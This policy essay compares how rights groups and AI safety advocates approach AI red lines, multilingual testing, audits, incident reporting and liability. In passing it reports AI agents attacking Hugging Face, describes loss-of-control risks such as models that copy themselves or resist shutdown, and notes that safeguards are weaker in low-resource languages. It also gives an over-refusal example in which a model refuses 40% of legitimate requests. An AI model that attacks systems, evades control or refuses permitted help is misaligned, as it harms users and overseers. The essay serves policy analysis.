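More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines by the end of July 2026. The organisations include Manushya Foundation, AI Safety Vietnam and Affinidi, a data company founded in Singapore. Of these three, only Manushya is a rights group. EngageMedia, SAFEnet, ELSAM, the Centre for Independent Journalism, Sinar Project and the Foundation for Media Alternatives are not on the list. They may have declined or not been asked. People from these groups may also have signed as individuals, since the campaign's website shows only its best-known individual signatories.

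Manushya may have signed the Call because it cared more about the proposed prohibition than the wording. The Call lists "systematic human rights violations" among the risks that AI could escalate, while Manushya's digital rights adviser, Linis-Dinco, refuses to class human rights violations as risks. She objected because a company can manage a risk or decide to accept it, but a prohibition doesn't give the company that choice.

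The text that Manushya signed also warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and that people may find it increasingly hard to control, but it does not mention extinction. No rights group in the region is known to have come closer to endorsing a warning about superintelligence. However, others drafted the text, and Manushya may have signed mainly for the parts about rights.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

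The Call's signatories asked for an international agreement, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. The two non-profits that manage the campaign, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, suggest a more modest plan in which, by then, a UN resolution could invite negotiations or a group of willing governments could launch them. In late November 2026 there was no sign of an agreement, and the autumn's main diplomatic texts had not opened negotiations on one.

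The nearest thing to agreement was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. It asks companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. It also asks UN members to consider a new institution that would bring governments together when a model crosses certain thresholds, but it does not set the thresholds. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was one of the first 22 signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Thirty-two states had signed by November, according to a UN envoy cited in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The United States and China were not among the original signatories. In the week of the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects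 any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. The declaration contains no red lines and does not mention human rights. None of the nine governments is Southeast Asian, though France's president said two weeks later that the number of leaders had risen to 18, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, which moves the date to late 2027. His envoy says the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

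Autonomous weapons show how slowly governments can agree on prohibitions. One of the Call's examples is a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, which governments have been discussing for over a decade. On 21 November they agreed to keep talking until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

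The campaign replies that determined smaller countries agreed to ban landmines without the great powers. The ban helped because a country can clear mines from its own territory, but Indonesia cannot remove the danger from a model in California by banning it at home. A large group of countries could, however, refuse to let companies sell models that break the rules, and President Macron has proposed making market access conditional on compliance. The effect would depend on how many customers the companies stood to lose.

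### Two lists of prohibitions

The campaign's managers give examples of red lines but do not endorse any particular one. Global Partners' *Drawing the Line* (2026) says there is broad agreement on a ban in four areas. Global Partners is a digital rights organisation based in London, so its list is evidence of the wider movement's views but only indirect evidence of Southeast Asian groups' views. EngageMedia's 2021 report also asked lawmakers to specify prohibited uses.

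| Possible prohibition | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Global Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Yes | Yes, if biometric |
| Social scoring | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Superhuman persuasion used on large populations | Any system designed to manipulate people or exploit their weaknesses |
| Predictive policing | Not listed | Yes |
| Killing without meaningful human control | Yes | Not listed |
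| AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | Not listed |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Not listed |
| Self-replication without human permission | Yes | Not listed |
| Systems that nobody can shut down | Yes | Not listed |
| Child sexual abuse images | Yes | Not listed |

Global Partners presents its four areas as examples, so an omission from the list does not imply disagreement. A rights organisation is also unlikely to defend child abuse images or automated nuclear launches.

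The differences come mainly from the test each group applies. Safety advocates usually ask how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach and whether it is reversible. Rights advocates ask whether any safeguard could make the system compatible with human rights. If better design or oversight would be enough, they can ask for that, but if the system's purpose is the problem, they want it banned.

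Suppose software sends police to districts where they made many arrests in the past, and officers wrongly stop 500 people a month as a result. A severity test would rank this far below a pandemic, because each stop is short and a court could compensate the person. A rights advocate would object that police are stopping people because of where they live, which more accurate software would not justify. Self-replication, by contrast, would rank high on severity but may not violate anyone's rights. If a model copies itself to other computers and nobody can find all the copies, the loss of control could be permanent.

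Global Partners overstates its case when it argues that its prohibitions merely apply existing law. It says that human rights law binds companies, but the main treaties bind states, and the UN principles for business are voluntary. Courts also normally judge necessity and proportionality case by case, whereas drawing a red line means assuming that no case could pass. That assumption is plausible for cameras that identify everyone in a city, whether or not they are suspected of anything. It is harder to defend for all predictive policing, which can mean forecasting burglaries by street or giving each resident a score. The EU AI Act bans only the scoring of individuals, and only when the prediction depends solely on profiling or personality traits.

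Even the agreement about mass surveillance is weaker than it looks in the table. In 2021, all of UNESCO's members, including every Southeast Asian state, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. But the recommendation is not binding, and many of those states already had the surveillance systems that EngageMedia criticised in its 2021 report. A ministry can always claim that its cameras are targeted, so a useful ban would have to define "mass", perhaps by the ratio of people scanned to people sought. That ratio is 2,500 to 1 if police scan 50,000 faces at a rally to find 20 suspects.

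Surveillance also seems to lose priority when safety advocates discuss red lines with diplomats. The Global Call's managers held six workshops in its first months, including one in Singapore, and report that the same six areas came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Mass surveillance, which appears on both lists, was not among them. The participants included government officials, who may find it easier to agree on limits for rogue AI than for their own police.

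### Joint meetings in New Delhi and Geneva

EngageMedia has worked directly with The Future Society, one of the Global Call's managers. According to IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South*, more than 40 organisations, researchers and policy specialists met for a roundtable on red lines on 18 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. The organisers included The Future Society and the Global Digital Justice Forum, a seven-group coalition that includes EngageMedia. IT for Change does not record what EngageMedia argued there.

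The participants used "red line" more broadly than the Global Call does. They discussed "baselines", economic and environmental conditions that every AI system should meet. They also wanted governments to treat labour law, competition policy and public purchasing as central to AI governance. In the issue brief that followed, IT for Change defines a red line as the point at which someone breaches a baseline. By that definition, running a data centre while nearby households in Batam go without water might cross a red line. A safety advocate who wants to ban self-replicating models could also support better water rules, but would probably worry that a treaty covering both would take even longer to negotiate.

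The two camps also met in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the UN Global Dialogue ended. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports 180 attendees, 70 of them from civil society. In one session, participants wanted red lines, duties on developers to keep their systems controllable, and workable rules on liability and compensation. Safety advocates have asked for controllability for years, and they gained a new argument for it three days after the meeting, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

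The Global Digital Justice Forum, EngageMedia's coalition, organised another session with the Global Digital Rights Coalition and the UN human rights office, where participants derived red lines from human rights law. They wanted governments to act on harms rights groups had already documented, without waiting for scientific consensus. They also argued that scale matters, as it does in the severity test, because enough surveillance can make a use unacceptable even if a single camera would not.

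Safety advocates also often say that governments should not wait for consensus, because proof of an uncontrollable model might arrive too late. The Geneva participants thought they already had the proof they needed. Each side could accept the other's conclusion but doubt its evidence. A forecast may not be enough to persuade a rights lawyer to support a ban, and a safety researcher may doubt that a collection of cases shows that a whole technology causes the harm. The accounts of the two sessions don't name the participants, so it is unclear whether anyone from a Southeast Asian rights group spoke.

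People who agree on "controllability" may also disagree about who should be in control. At the Barbados meeting where Guterres made his appeal, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that governments buying AI should be able to switch it off, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. This would protect a small country if a foreign AI agent malfunctioned, but it would also let a Southeast Asian government turn off a chatbot on the eve of an election.

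### Testing models in regional languages

Rights groups and safety advocates are closest to agreement in asking developers to test models in languages such as Khmer and Burmese. Developers write most of their safety examples in English, so a model may be able to answer a dangerous request in Khmer but fail to identify it as one it should refuse.

Two exercises led by Singapore produced results in 2025. In the first, people from nine Asian countries tried to elicit cultural stereotypes from four models, and more of the biased answers came from prompts in regional languages than in English. In the second, safety institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages, including Malay. The safeguards worked somewhat less well outside English and were weakest against deliberate attempts to bypass them. The testers also found AI graders unreliable without human reviewers, so a developer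 that tests in Malay without Malay speakers may miss failures. Companies have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, which may have better safeguards.

The evidence from 2026 is more general. Participants at the Geneva convening heard that safeguards are significantly easier to defeat in languages with little digital text. In a paper, the UN panel stresses the value of testing in national languages, and one of its members, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, said that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Neither account includes figures for a Southeast Asian language. Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese have millions of web pages, while Lao and Burmese have far fewer, so safeguards that work in Indonesian may fail in Lao.

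A test translated from English can miss failures that occur in other languages. At the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. In some African languages, the usual phrase for this literally means that she has thrown away water, so a health chatbot might miss the emergency (Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026)). A tester who only translated English questions would be unlikely to try that phrase.

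The network plans tests in several languages, a classification of harms to women that could support incident reporting, and guidance for governments that buy AI. It is also writing a Global South AI Safety Report on risks, gaps in regulation and missing infrastructure, and expects to publish the first full edition in time for the 2027 summit in Switzerland. None of the five founding partners named at the launch is Southeast Asian. Unless the network recruits partners from the region, its report could repeat the problem it wants to solve, using evidence from India, Brazil and Africa in place of evidence from Cambodia.

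Both camps should also want to know when a model refuses too much. Suppose testers make 100 dangerous requests in Burmese and 100 legitimate ones, such as how to find a lawyer after an arrest. The model refuses 90 of the dangerous requests and 40 of the legitimate ones. An institute that publishes only the first figure will report that the model is 90% safe and leave out what a rights group will notice, which is that the model failed 40% of the people who needed help.

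Better language skills also create a problem, because a model that understands Khmer well enough to refuse dangerous requests can also be used to read Cambodian dissidents' posts. Rights groups can still support the testing, since security services will want good translation with or without it. But the groups have reason to ask who will see the results and what else the developer will do with the training data.

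### Do they want the same audits?

Almost everyone now favours independent audits. The signatories of the September call want mandatory testing and access for outside evaluators. The Global Call's managers suggest that national regulators license and audit advanced systems, with an international body to verify compliance. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has asked for independent verification and common limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). In Paris, governments and companies promised "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Developers made a weaker commitment to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements.

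Civil society participants at the 2025 Kuala Lumpur dialogue also asked for independent oversight, but of how police use AI. The evaluators in the Paris plan would mainly check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, or shows signs of escaping control. To audit a police force, an evaluator would need the watchlist, the purchase contract, the legal basis for each search and a record of what happened to the people the system flagged. The developer usually does not have these. A government could therefore support strict audits of OpenAI while leaving its own police unaudited.

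Rights groups and safety advocates also mean different things when they call for "independent" audits. Safety advocates mostly want evaluators who do not depend on the developer. A state safety institute can meet that condition and still answer to the minister who bought the cameras. One law could require both kinds of independence.

### Who reports an incident, and to whom?

Rights groups and safety advocates agree more on incident reporting. Both want someone to record failures so that others can learn from them, and both want to hear about failures before they become disasters. Guterres has called for openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

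Rights groups and safety advocates disagree about what counts as an incident. The Paris signatories want to share information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other signs of serious harm. The July attack on Hugging Face clearly qualifies. A wrongful arrest in Kuala Lumpur after a false face match probably does not, but it would fall within the broader definition that Ramzy M. of SAFEnet proposed for Indonesia. A single register could cover both kinds of incident, with different deadlines and investigators for each.

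It is harder to agree on who should receive the reports. The Paris signatories describe exchanges between companies and governments, which makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit if it became public too soon. But when the police caused the harm, a confidential report to the government may reach only the ministry responsible. Rights groups need an independent recipient, prompt notice to the people affected and eventual publication.

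The same difficulty affects whistleblowers. Policy makers in Paris promised secure channels for employees and others with reasonable concerns about systemic risks. The obvious case is an engineer who reveals that a company hid a dangerous test result. But a Malaysian official who reveals that the police misused a face-recognition system may face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act, which the Centre for Independent Journalism wants repealed. Malaysia was not among the first signatories, and even if it joined, the official would have to persuade a court that one police force's face-recognition system was a systemic risk.

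### Who pays for the harm?

Both camps want developers to face consequences. At the New Delhi launch, Amir Banifatemi, an executive at the technology company Cognizant, complained that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Mottley thinks an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. AlgorithmWatch doubts that superintelligence deserves so much attention, but it wants governments to enforce existing laws against the companies. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says people are losing control of the companies, not the technology, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

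The Paris signatories accept less than this. Policy makers there recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages", partly to give companies legal certainty. One person wrongly cut off from food aid by an AI system has not suffered large-scale damage, though thousands of such people together might have. EngageMedia's 2023 essay called for liability whenever an AI system causes harm. The participants in Geneva also wanted training for judges, since a right to compensation is of little use if courts don't understand the claim.

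The two sides agree on the rule for disasters caused by a developer, but their agreement on ordinary injustices caused by a government is mostly verbal. If police arrest the wrong man because they trusted an AI system's false match, a law on developer liability might let him sue the supplier. The supplier would answer that it had told the police to check every match, so he would also need a claim against the police.

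Stricter liability for developers could also harm the people rights groups defend. A company that is liable for whatever its customers do with a model has good reason to monitor them and record what they type. Those records might help catch someone planning an attack, but they would also be available to a prosecutor in Jakarta or Bangkok who wanted to know which activist had asked a chatbot how to organise a protest.
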